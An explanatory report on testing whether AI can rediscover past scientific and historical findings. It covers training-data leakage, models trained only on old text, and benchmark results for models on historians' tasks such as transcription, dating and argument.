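The model's questions did resemble the later literature in topic and wording, which Mao attributes to memory of what became relevant. Its questions for the period after training showed the same resemblance, so some of it may just reflect a good knowledge of the field. The only sign of more specific memory was that the model proposed some questions whose assumptions later research had overturned, and it did so only for the earliest period. Astronomers had been discussing those results the longest, so the model had probably read about them more often.

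### How long a new finding stays new

Choosing a finding from after the knowledge cutoff avoids most of these difficulties, but only until developers release a model with a later cutoff. The ICLR 2026 problems in AInstein were safe from this kind of leakage for the models in that study. The training data of a model with a late-2026 cutoff may well include the papers and articles about the test.

Keeping the answers unpublished gives evaluators a little more control. In February 2026, mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, using ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia got the best result, solving six within the week allowed. Once solutions are public, though, later models can learn them.

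Replacing the questions regularly also makes it hard to measure progress. If one model scores 40% on last year's findings and its successor scores 60% on this year's, the successor may be better or the new questions may be easier. An evaluator can check by giving the new questions to the old model too, if its developer still offers it.

A finding published last month is the least likely to be in a model's training data, but other scholars have had no time to check it for mistakes. If historians have tested a case for thirty years, its answer is much more reliable, but the case is probably in every current model's training data. One way to avoid this trade-off is to use the old case with a model trained only on text from before anyone had solved it.

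## Models trained only on text from before the discovery

If a language model is trained only on text from 1904 or earlier, its training data cannot include Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. A date limit like this is the strictest way to withhold an answer, but it requires training a new model on old books. The models researchers have built this way so far are small, and later knowledge has leaked into several of them.

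### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh of McGill University, David Harel of the Weizmann Institute and three colleagues proposed a formal version, which they call the Einstein Test. It asks whether an AI system can reproduce a breakthrough on the scale of relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics from what people knew beforehand. It would go as follows:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
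2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough the system has not seen. They collect everything known up to that point and take out anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it had no outside source of knowledge in training.
3. The testing team tells the system which problems the scientists of the time were stuck on. They try to avoid a "guiding hand", such as drawing attention to facts that only later turned out to be crucial.
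4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for the result of an experiment, they supply the data, provided people of the period had the data or could have obtained it. If not, they say so, and the system can design a different experiment, which the experts must get carried out.
5. The system continues until it says it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, its answer must be formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

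The third step is harder than it looks. For special relativity, the proposers suggest asking the system to explain either the behaviour of light or time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks). Time dilation is a consequence of Einstein's theory that nobody had measured by 1905, so asking the system to explain it gives away part of the answer.

The fifth step has a similar problem. In its mature form, Lorentz's aether theory predicts the same measurements as special relativity. Lorentz published most of it in 1904, so it would be in the collection, and a system could more or less copy it. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the result would be formally equivalent to Einstein's theory. Natural selection has no equations to compare, so the judges would again have to mark an essay.

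Collins, a sociologist of science, raises a broader objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Collins argues that computers do well in closed spaces, where people have already agreed on what counts as data, and that BACON's planetary tables were one such space. A curated collection of pre-1905 physics is another. The research assistants in the fourth step make that collection a little less closed, because the system can request measurements that nobody thought to include.

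The proposers deliberately leave much undecided, including time limits and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass. They acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of the collection would be a significant challenge. Cost is another problem, because nearly every breakthrough would need its own model. For example, a model trained on everything up to 1904 can't be used to test whether it could have discovered natural selection.

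### Hassabis's 1911 proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler and better-known test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. According to an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*), Hassabis thinks this would test for general-purpose AI.

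The cutoff year greatly affects how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity. He had also argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and that gravity should therefore bend light. The geometry he later needed was already in print. A model with a 1911 cutoff would still have to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years. A 1904 cutoff would test the whole chain of reasoning, starting with special relativity, but the model would be much less likely to succeed.

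Weeks before the summit, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Hassabis's company, argued in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't make this kind of discovery. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis that would explain an observation. Einstein had too few measurements for induction, and he couldn't have deduced his premises, because deduction starts from premises. So he must have reached them by abduction, which he described as a jump.

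Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises if given them, but calls it "structurally incapable" of forming them. Zahavy proposes giving models a simulated physical world to reason about. The argument rests on one historical example, not an experiment, and doesn't show that a model trained on text could never form such premises. It does suggest checking, in a 1911 test, whether the model adds a premise of its own or only develops the ones Einstein had already published.

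The other evidence is mixed. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. As 张 reports, the model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. But it was trained on orbits rather than books, so the result is little evidence about a model trained on the writings of Newton's successors. Mullainathan also describes AI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős as a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced some small new abstractions, although it combined them with ideas already in the literature. Collins, writing just after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, was not persuaded, since mathematics is also a closed space.

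### A physicist from 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's proposal with an earlier cutoff. Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, tests whether a model trained only on text from before 1900 can arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

The model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla first trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text, then on more physics texts, and then on example answers to physics questions. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many answers and an automatic procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in future.

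The questions in this last stage were about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal), radioactive decay, and the glow of hot objects. The model had to reason about why its physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and the card names a later version, v11, as the best. The individual answers are more informative than the overall score, which doesn't show which ideas the model reached on its own.

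Most of those answers failed. 张 reports that the model usually produced plausible-sounding physics in the style of its sources without grasping how the phenomena were related. In its best answer, on the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy.

This may not be as close to Einstein's idea as it sounds, though. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were irregular, independent pulses in the aether, so the model could have picked up the phrase from its training text. To show that it had described something like Einstein's packets, the model would have had to state that each pulse's energy depends on the light's colour, or derive some other consequence that Stokes's pulses don't have.

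Hla also gave the model substantial hints. For general relativity, the prompt included the elevator thought experiment, Einstein's own argument about the closed box. This hint supplies much of what Zahavy calls the jump.

The later training stages could also have taught the model things that the old text did not contain. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers freely written by a modern language model. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because whoever designs the scoring knows what was later discovered. If the scoring favours answers that resemble modern physics, thousands of rounds of training can gradually teach the model ideas from after the cutoff. If GPT-1900 had succeeded, it would have been difficult to tell how much of its success came from the text from before 1900.

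### Two larger models

The largest of these old-text models is Talkie-1930, from a non-profit called talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

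They suggest testing such a model on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no results for these. They did test it on programming in Python, a language created about sixty years after its cutoff. The model saw a few sample programs and then had 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to a sample. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus, a tiny step but one it can't have memorised.

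TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Its developers took more care than Hla to keep modern language out of the later training. They accepted a sample answer only if all its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", appeared in a particular passage from before 1913. But a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people then checked these for knowledge from after 1913. TypewriterLM itself wrote the questions for the larger set of 287,860 examples.

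Talkie's developers also started with old material, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used one Claude model to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this makes its behaviour less authentic. After this process, a smaller early version answered in the numbered lists familiar from the modern web.

### Measuring leaks

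Developers can check whether a model was trained on any text from after its cutoff date by asking it about later events. For this purpose, TypewriterLM's developers collected 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines.

They first measured how surprising each model found a description of each event. If the model gives a description the probability *p*, and the description is *n* bytes long (roughly *n* letters), then:

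surprise = −log₂(*p*) / *n*

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.60 on descriptions of later ones. Talkie showed a similar rise. This would be expected if the training text didn't cover the later events, but it is weak evidence of that. Descriptions of recent events contain unfamiliar words and names, so the average can rise even if the training text covered a few of those events.

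*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that a rise in surprise can't by itself show where a model's knowledge ends. The paper measured surprise year by year using histories compiled after the cutoff. Surprise rose after 1840, but it also rose in other models trained on older text, whether or not their text stopped at 1840. One of those models had trained on a collection that included the test history.

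The other method was to ask each model what it knew about an event and when it happened. The developers dropped events whose descriptions contained the year and any that a modern Gemini model got wrong, which left 1,744. Gemini then marked the answers. To meet the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. On the lenient standard, a correct detail was enough.

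| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled, lenient (strict) | Later events recalled, lenient (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% (34.5%) | 0.9% (0.0%) |
| TypewriterLM, larger example set | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% (6.2%) | 0.6% (0.1%) |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% (5.6%) | 0.2% (0.0%) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% (0.2%) | 0.1% (0.0%) |
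| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, gets a perfect score for avoiding leaks, but only because it can recall almost nothing. If a model can't recall the Battle of Waterloo, its failure to recall Hiroshima doesn't show that its training data excluded Hiroshima. Recall of later events is a useful measure of leakage only if the model can also recall earlier ones.

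Dividing the two rates gives a rough correction. TypewriterLM recalled 0.6% of later events, or about seven. If it recalls only 20.3% of the events covered in its training data, that data may cover about 3% of the later events (0.6 / 20.3), or about 35. The same calculation for Talkie gives 1.7%, or about 17 events. Talkie's higher rate in the table therefore probably reflects better recall rather than more contaminated data.

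This correction assumes that leaked events are as easy to recall as earlier ones. Leaked events probably appear in only a few stray volumes, which would make them harder to recall and the true number higher than the estimate. Lucky guesses under lenient marking would make the estimate too high.

For a rediscovery test, a model's average recall of later events matters less than whether its training text contained the one crucial fact. A model could recall none of the later events listed on Wikipedia and still have been trained on a page about general relativity. Evaluators would need a separate set of questions about the discovery, its vocabulary and the people involved.

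### Where the leaks come from

Some leaks come from wrong dates. Harvard's records give the print year of an ordinary book, but for a journal or other series they may give the year the series began. TypewriterLM's developers traced one leak, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. A second leak, found in an early version of the model, was about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It probably came from the journal of the House of Representatives, which was dated to the eighteenth century because it began in 1789. The developers have not found the source of a third leak, about the International Labour Organization.

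Correctly dated books can also leak later information. A publisher may reprint an old text with a new introduction, or an editor may add footnotes that mention later events. This is a particular danger in history, where scholars mostly read medieval chronicles in modern editions. A footnote in one of these might well give the solution to the problem the evaluator wants to use.

Levine and colleagues trained a program to recognise anachronisms and removed the documents it flagged, but it missed some. An early 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie gave Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The full version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

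Digitizing old texts can also introduce errors. Ordinary text-recognition software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. They are building their own recognition software for old documents to avoid this.

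### What a small model's failure shows

There isn't enough old text to train a very large model. Leading modern models are trained on trillions of words, while TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, repeated about two and a half times. Levine and colleagues think they could eventually collect more than a trillion tokens, and that this would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The shortage is worse for earlier cutoffs because people printed far less in 1700 than in 1900.

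*A Language Model from 1913* shows the effect on ability with results from a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. On the easier questions, where guessing would get about 25%, GPT-1900 scored 36.7%, TypewriterLM 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4%. A model that struggles with primary-school science would not be expected to discover quantum mechanics, so its failure to do so is very weak evidence about whether a much larger model could.

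Some of the gap between these models and modern ones comes from the tests. TypewriterLM's developers took a test of everyday common sense, kept only timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had the questions rewritten in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, just above Talkie's 52.3%. Posing a discovery problem in modern English may therefore make a model trained on old text look worse than it is.

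Levine and colleagues separated the effect of old text from the effect of size by building a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computing but trained on text from the web. The twin did better on average, especially on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

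A twin would also help in interpreting a failed rediscovery test. The evaluator could ask it to explain the argument for general relativity, which it has almost certainly read about. If it can't do so coherently, models of that size are too weak for the task, and the old-text model's failure isn't evidence about whether AI can make discoveries. If the twin explains the argument well, the failure is slightly stronger evidence, though explaining a known theory is much easier than inventing it.

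Success would be far more informative than failure. If a model as weak as Talkie arrived at a major past discovery and nobody could find a leak, memory would be a poor explanation. The result would not show whether the model could make new discoveries.

Historians could use the same models. Talkie's cutoff is more than twenty years before Ventris concluded that the Linear B tablets were in Greek, so the decipherment would be a natural test. Most of the Pylos tablets were excavated in 1939 or later, so the evaluator would have to supply them, much as the Einstein Test's research assistants supply experiments. The transcriptions would need care because modern ones write the signs with the sounds Ventris gave them. A model as limited as Talkie would probably fail, for the reasons just given.

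A test on the Florence baptistery doesn't require such an old model. A 1913 cutoff would be a handicap, because the training text would not include Walter Horn's research from the 1930s on the stonework. A 2023 cutoff would work. Researchers in finance have already trained small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, so that forecasts can't benefit from hindsight. The largest has 4 billion parameters, so it would have the same weakness.

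### Sounding like the past

Commercial models are trained on too much text from after the discovery for a strict rediscovery test, but they may be better than models trained only on old text at representing how people in the past thought and wrote. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model using 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. A typical question specifies a setting, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and the model has to give an answer that fits it.

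In one version of the test, the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the real historical answer compared with several wrong or anachronistic ones, which was possible only with models whose inner workings are open. Talkie came first, and on questions about missing phrases and sentences it gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for its modern twin. But a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved from 8.6% to 36.2% on these questions after some extra training on period text, so most of Talkie's advantage on them doesn't require a clean model.

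In the other version, the models wrote their own answers and a Claude model compared them with real passages and decoys. Separate software estimated the date of the style. Here are some of the results, with higher scores better except in the last column:

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given setting | Knowledge and inference | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
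| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 years |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 years |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 years |

Talkie beat GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, at writing in a given setting, but the models of 2026 are far ahead of both. They still aren't fully convincing. Real passages average 90 on the writing scale, and Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate whatever seems old-fashioned, with too many *thees* and *thous* and overly pious women. They can often spot these faults when asked to choose between their own weak answer and the real one.

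The commercial models could have been trained on some of the 187 texts. The researchers avoided famous books and tested for memorization by asking four models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the texts. The models got none right in 240 tries, so memorization probably doesn't explain the scores.

Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about the differences between past and present, which wouldn't require excluding later text from their training data. That may be right for a chatbot that students talk to, but it doesn't help with a rediscovery test, because a model can write perfect 1904 prose even if its training data includes what Einstein published in 1905.

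### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a large modern model to ignore everything after 1904 changes the prompt but leaves the model's parameters, and whatever they store, unchanged. It would be much cheaper than training a model only on earlier text, but the model may still reason with facts it declines to state. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions that a model should decline because people at the time didn't know the answer, but declining them doesn't show that the model reasons without that knowledge.

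*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this by having nine models answer 470 yes-or-no forecasting questions that had since been settled. The models had to pretend that the date was earlier than any of the outcomes. Some outcomes came after a model's training data ended, so the model really didn't know them. If pretending worked, a model should do equally well on these questions and the others, provided they were about equally difficult. The study found that pretending didn't work.

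Better prompts help to some extent. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompted cutoffs on factual, semantic and counterfactual questions and found both potential and limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reduced leakage of later knowledge with recall-based prompting, but warns that the method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

Those tests look for later knowledge in a model's answers, but in a rediscovery test that knowledge can shape an answer without appearing in it. A model that knows about general relativity might never mention 1915 and still choose the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit as the clue to follow, over all the other puzzles of 1911. Its argument would look like a discovery, and nothing in the text would show that it had started from the known result. Renaming also takes little effort, but it would fail here because the model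 in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* recognised relativity from its algebra alone.

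## What models have scored on historians' tasks

Most tests of AI on historical work are less strict than tests that use a model trained on old texts. Researchers give ordinary commercial models tasks that historians have already done and count how often the answers match. The tasks range from transcribing a page to arguing a case, with increasing need for interpretation. Many of the published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, so readers need the dates to interpret the scores.

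### Transcribing handwriting

Mark Humphries, who came across the sugar-loaf reading, and Lianne Leddy have tested models for several years on the same 50 documents. These are English letters, minutes, journals and legal papers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, totalling about 10,000 words. The answer key is an exact transcription. The main score is the *character error rate*, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate counts whole words instead, and it is higher because one misplaced comma makes a whole word count as wrong.

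Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* gives the results from November 2025. The lenient columns leave out punctuation, capitals, and ambiguous or illegible passages.

| Model | Character errors, strict | Word errors, strict | Character errors, lenient | Word errors, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
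| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| OpenAI (model not named) | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |

In a study from the 1980s, experienced typists had a character error rate of 0.95% and novices 3.2%. Gemini's rate on the strict count falls between the two, and the typists had the easier task of copying typescript. Humphries concludes that Gemini has effectively solved the problem of reading English handwriting.

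In 61% of its mistakes, Gemini replaced what was on the page with something more probable, for example by correcting the writer's spelling. The result reads well but may lose evidence, since an odd spelling can help identify a writer or a region.

Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a 2026 follow-up, describes a way to catch most of the remaining errors. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription had 139 wrong words, not counting capitals and punctuation. Humphries compared it with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and checked the 374 places where either differed from it. Those places contained 106 of the errors, or 76%. In the other 33, all three models had made the same mistake, about a third of the time by tidying a spelling ("Moose" for "Mooss"). A reading that all three models agree on is therefore very probably right, but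 the errors they share lean toward tidier spellings.

In *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job*, alix-tz disputes that the problem is solved and criticises a similar announcement by Dan Cohen that relied on three English documents. An archive's website already summarised one of them, a letter by the mathematician George Boole, which may have helped the model. In another transcription that Cohen called perfect, Gemini wrongly reported that the writer had crossed out a word, and it made up a reason for the crossing-out. Humphries and Leddy used many more pages and tried to pick ones that weren't in the training data, but their result also covers only English, from two centuries.

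RISE, a collection of humanities tests run at the University of Basel, includes a test on harder scripts, in fifteenth-century German manuscripts. The model has to transcribe the text, find the folio numbers and separate the main text from additions in the margin. As of October 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 88.4 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.1. The leading models score 98 or 99 on old German print.

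Newer models don't always score higher on these tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.1 on the manuscripts, below its predecessor, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, still had the highest score for reading 1940s index cards. A single run can also give a misleading score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.0 and 25.4 on the same set of company minutes within about a week, presumably because of a changed setting or badly formatted output.

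### Recalling facts

In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 95.8% of the world history questions in a widely used multiple-choice test at high-school level. That year Hauser and colleagues tested seven models on graduate-level questions, using answers from Seshat, a database of past societies that researchers have been compiling since 2011. Each question names a society, a period and a feature, such as a type of fortification, and the model chooses one of four labels, which separate documented features from inferred ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 33.6%. Random guessing would score 25%.

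These figures are *balanced accuracy*, the share of correct answers calculated separately for each of the four labels and then averaged. Suppose the right label is "present" for 70 questions out of 100. A model that always answers "present" has a plain accuracy of 70%, but its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, the same as guessing. The choice of measure can change the ranking. AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a Stanford page with results for each question, lists plain accuracy, by which Llama 3.1 70B is slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, with both at about 53%.

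The labels make the test harder because a model that knows a kingdom had law courts gets no credit for answering "present" if the researchers only inferred the courts from indirect evidence. The 46% score therefore probably understates how much the models knew about these societies. It may be a fairer measure of whether they knew how good the evidence was, which a historian also has to know.

The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, and all the models did better on earlier periods than on later ones. These results don't cover current models, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the Seshat test with the models of late 2026. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were still largely untested in history and archaeology.

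### Reading an unfamiliar source

Historians have to identify a new document before they can use it as evidence. Davis tested ChatGPT o4-mini-high on this task in April 2025, using photographs of the Genoa Psalter of 1516, which prints the psalms in parallel columns of Hebrew, Greek, Arabic, Aramaic and Latin. The model recognised a sixteenth-century psalter and named the right psalm. It also read heavily abbreviated Latin that Davis couldn't find online, correctly expanding "aias" to "animas". Finally, it explained that a note on Psalm 19 mentions Christopher Columbus because the editor had connected his voyages with a verse about words reaching the end of the world.

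The same model counted four columns on the page, which has eight. In a second session it counted five, but Davis abandoned that session after noticing that the photograph included the library's label, which named the book. With the label cropped out, ChatGPT still identified the Genoa Psalter and listed all eight columns from their printed headings, but it missed a column of handwritten notes in the margin. When Davis asked about the commentary at the foot of the page, it got the first few words roughly right and made up the rest. Davis thought it was often answering from what such a page usually contains rather than from the image.

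The historian Benjamin Breen was more impressed by similar trials in January 2025. In Res Obscura's *The leading AI models are now good historians*, he reports that GPT-4o transcribed a passage of sixteenth-century Italian handwriting with about half a dozen small errors, none of which changed the meaning. OpenAI's o1 was then given a page from a 1770s Mexican medical manuscript to transcribe, translate and interpret. It misread "phisica" as "poética", which turned a physical explanation into a poetic one, but it also detected a small object on a figure's chest that Breen had missed.

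o1 suggested a date in the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century, at least half a century too early. Breen doesn't comment on this, although the date is the one part of the interpretation with a firm answer. It is easy to be generous when marking a fluent analysis without a key. As Willison (2025) notes, Breen gave the models the sources in every trial, so these are tests of reading and say little about what the models had memorised.

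*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces HistBench, a much larger test with 414 questions by more than 40 contributors, including doctoral students and specialists. The questions involve manuscripts, inscriptions, images, audio and video in 29 languages, and each has a short answer that a marker can check. The team also built HistAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for reading handwriting, translating, tracing images and searching scholarly literature.

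The 2026 version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* reports these scores:

| System | Correct on first try | Correct at least once in two tries |
|---|---|---|
| HistAgent, using GPT-4o | 28.50% | 36.47% |
| Open Deep Research | 19.57% | 25.12% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 18.60% | not given |
| Grok 3 | 17.63% | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.98% | not given |

If every question were equally hard for HistAgent and its two tries were independent, the second column would show 1 − (1 − 0.285)² = 49%. The real figure is well below that, so most of its failures were on questions it had little chance of answering correctly, and a second try helped only a little. The scores may be low partly because the reviewers tested the questions on language models before accepting them and wanted questions that would challenge current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even the version of the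 paper published in 2026 shows what older models could do.

### Dating and attribution

Dating is one of the few interpretive tasks that researchers can test in bulk, because thousands of objects already have accepted dates. Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca, the model for Greek inscriptions that gave an average of 421 BC for the disputed Athenian decrees, on inscriptions they had kept out of its training data. They hid stretches of up to ten letters and had Ithaca restore them. Its first suggestion was right 62% of the time. Historians working alone were right 25% of the time, and those who could see Ithaca's suggestions were right 72% of the time. Ithaca also picked the right region out of 84 in 71% of cases, and its dates were on average about 30 years from the accepted range.

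In July 2025, the same group published Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions, in *Nature*. Its dates were on average 13 years from the accepted range, and it picked the right Roman province out of 62 in 72% of cases. It also retrieves similar inscriptions, so a historian can check its suggestion against them.

The team tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Historians disagree about when Augustus composed it. Aeneas's probabilities had two peaks, a small one in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, which match the two main scholarly views. This is a sensible answer, but it is no more independent of scholars' datings than Ithaca's was. The text also ends with Augustus giving his age, which points to AD 13 or 14, so a careful reader would favour the later peak too.

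General-purpose models have had trouble even putting documents in order. One question in the Polish school-leaving exam asked which of three quoted documents came first. Trzoss and colleagues found that two Gemini models and Grok 4 got it right every time, GPT-5.4 got it right once in three tries, and the other four models never did.

*AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) showed how much depends on the way the work is organised. It used the *Shiji*, a Chinese history from about 94 BC that spreads its account of a single war across the biographies of the people who fought in it. Experts had assigned a range of months to each of 244 sentences. The score was the number of months in both the answer and the experts' range, divided by the number in either. If the experts' range is January to April and the answer is March to June, two months are in both and six are in at least one,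 so the score is 33%.

A model asked directly for the dates scored 17.1%, human annotators scored 81.3%, and Lu and colleagues' system of cooperating agents scored 86.2%. Working in small steps, the system identifies the people in each sentence, groups sentences that share a time marker, and looks for flashbacks. It uses a date from one biography in another only after checking that both describe the same event. That last step is the hardest, and on cases that required it, scores fell to 71.2% for the system, 67.1% for the annotators and 11.1% for direct prompting.

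Lu and colleagues repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and each did far better inside the system than when asked directly. Claude Opus 5 averaged 90.7%. The sample is small, with six cases from one famous book, and the people who built the system also ran the comparison. But the models have surely read a lot about the *Shiji*, and that didn't help them much when they had to date everything at once.

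### Arguing a case

In a third trial, Breen gave o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet notes for a book on William James and Francis Galton and asked for new interpretations. o1 produced eight, which Breen found well informed but predictable, about what a first-year doctoral student would write. Breen's professional opinion is useful, but the task had no answer key, and another historian might have rated the same ideas quite differently.

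*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (April 2026) describes ProHist-Bench, a test that tries to replace such impressions with marking rules. Historians wrote 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, with reference answers based on 125 works of scholarship and primary sources. They also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. A model's score is the points it earns minus its penalties, divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero. The language model DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers, and its marks correlated at 0.77 with historians' marks on a sample of 50 answers. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models tested, and it came second on the main tasks.

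| Model | Score on terms, facts and reasoning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 28.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (thinking) | 26.73 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 14.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 12.99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.72 |

Most of the criteria behind these very low scores give credit for particular facts, so a correct answer that leaves out a lot scores badly. The best model's score therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong 72% of the time. A longer prompt written in professional terms doubled Claude's score to 26.01, which suggests that its first answers left out facts it could have supplied. A comparison with about 20 history professors and doctoral students is easier to interpret. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning and on writing exam-style essays, but fell far behind historians with access to books on explaining terms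 and reporting facts.

Most models met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for bringing together conflicting views, and the best met 23%. Short answers do not easily explain this weakness. The baptistery problem demanded the same skill, and ProHist-Bench probably tests it too little, because the historians threw out questions that were too contested to mark. The key also has at least one error, in a sample question that dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

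Results on the Polish exam were almost the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the students who sat the papers averaged 44.1%. But Trzoss and colleagues found that when an essay topic called for an argument against the proposition, models often agreed with it anyway. GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side, so we can't learn much about an essay's argument from its mark.

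Jim Clifford, a historian at the University of Saskatchewan, ran a small test with a newer model and a better answer key. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, Clifford (2026) describes asking Claude Fable why the Labour Group won the 1898 election in West Ham, on the edge of London. In his own book, Clifford argues that a water famine caused by drought was central. Claude Fable gave a fluent version of the standard explanation, citing new trade unions, the strikes of 1889 and municipal socialism. It guessed that an environmental factor was also involved and suggested flooding.

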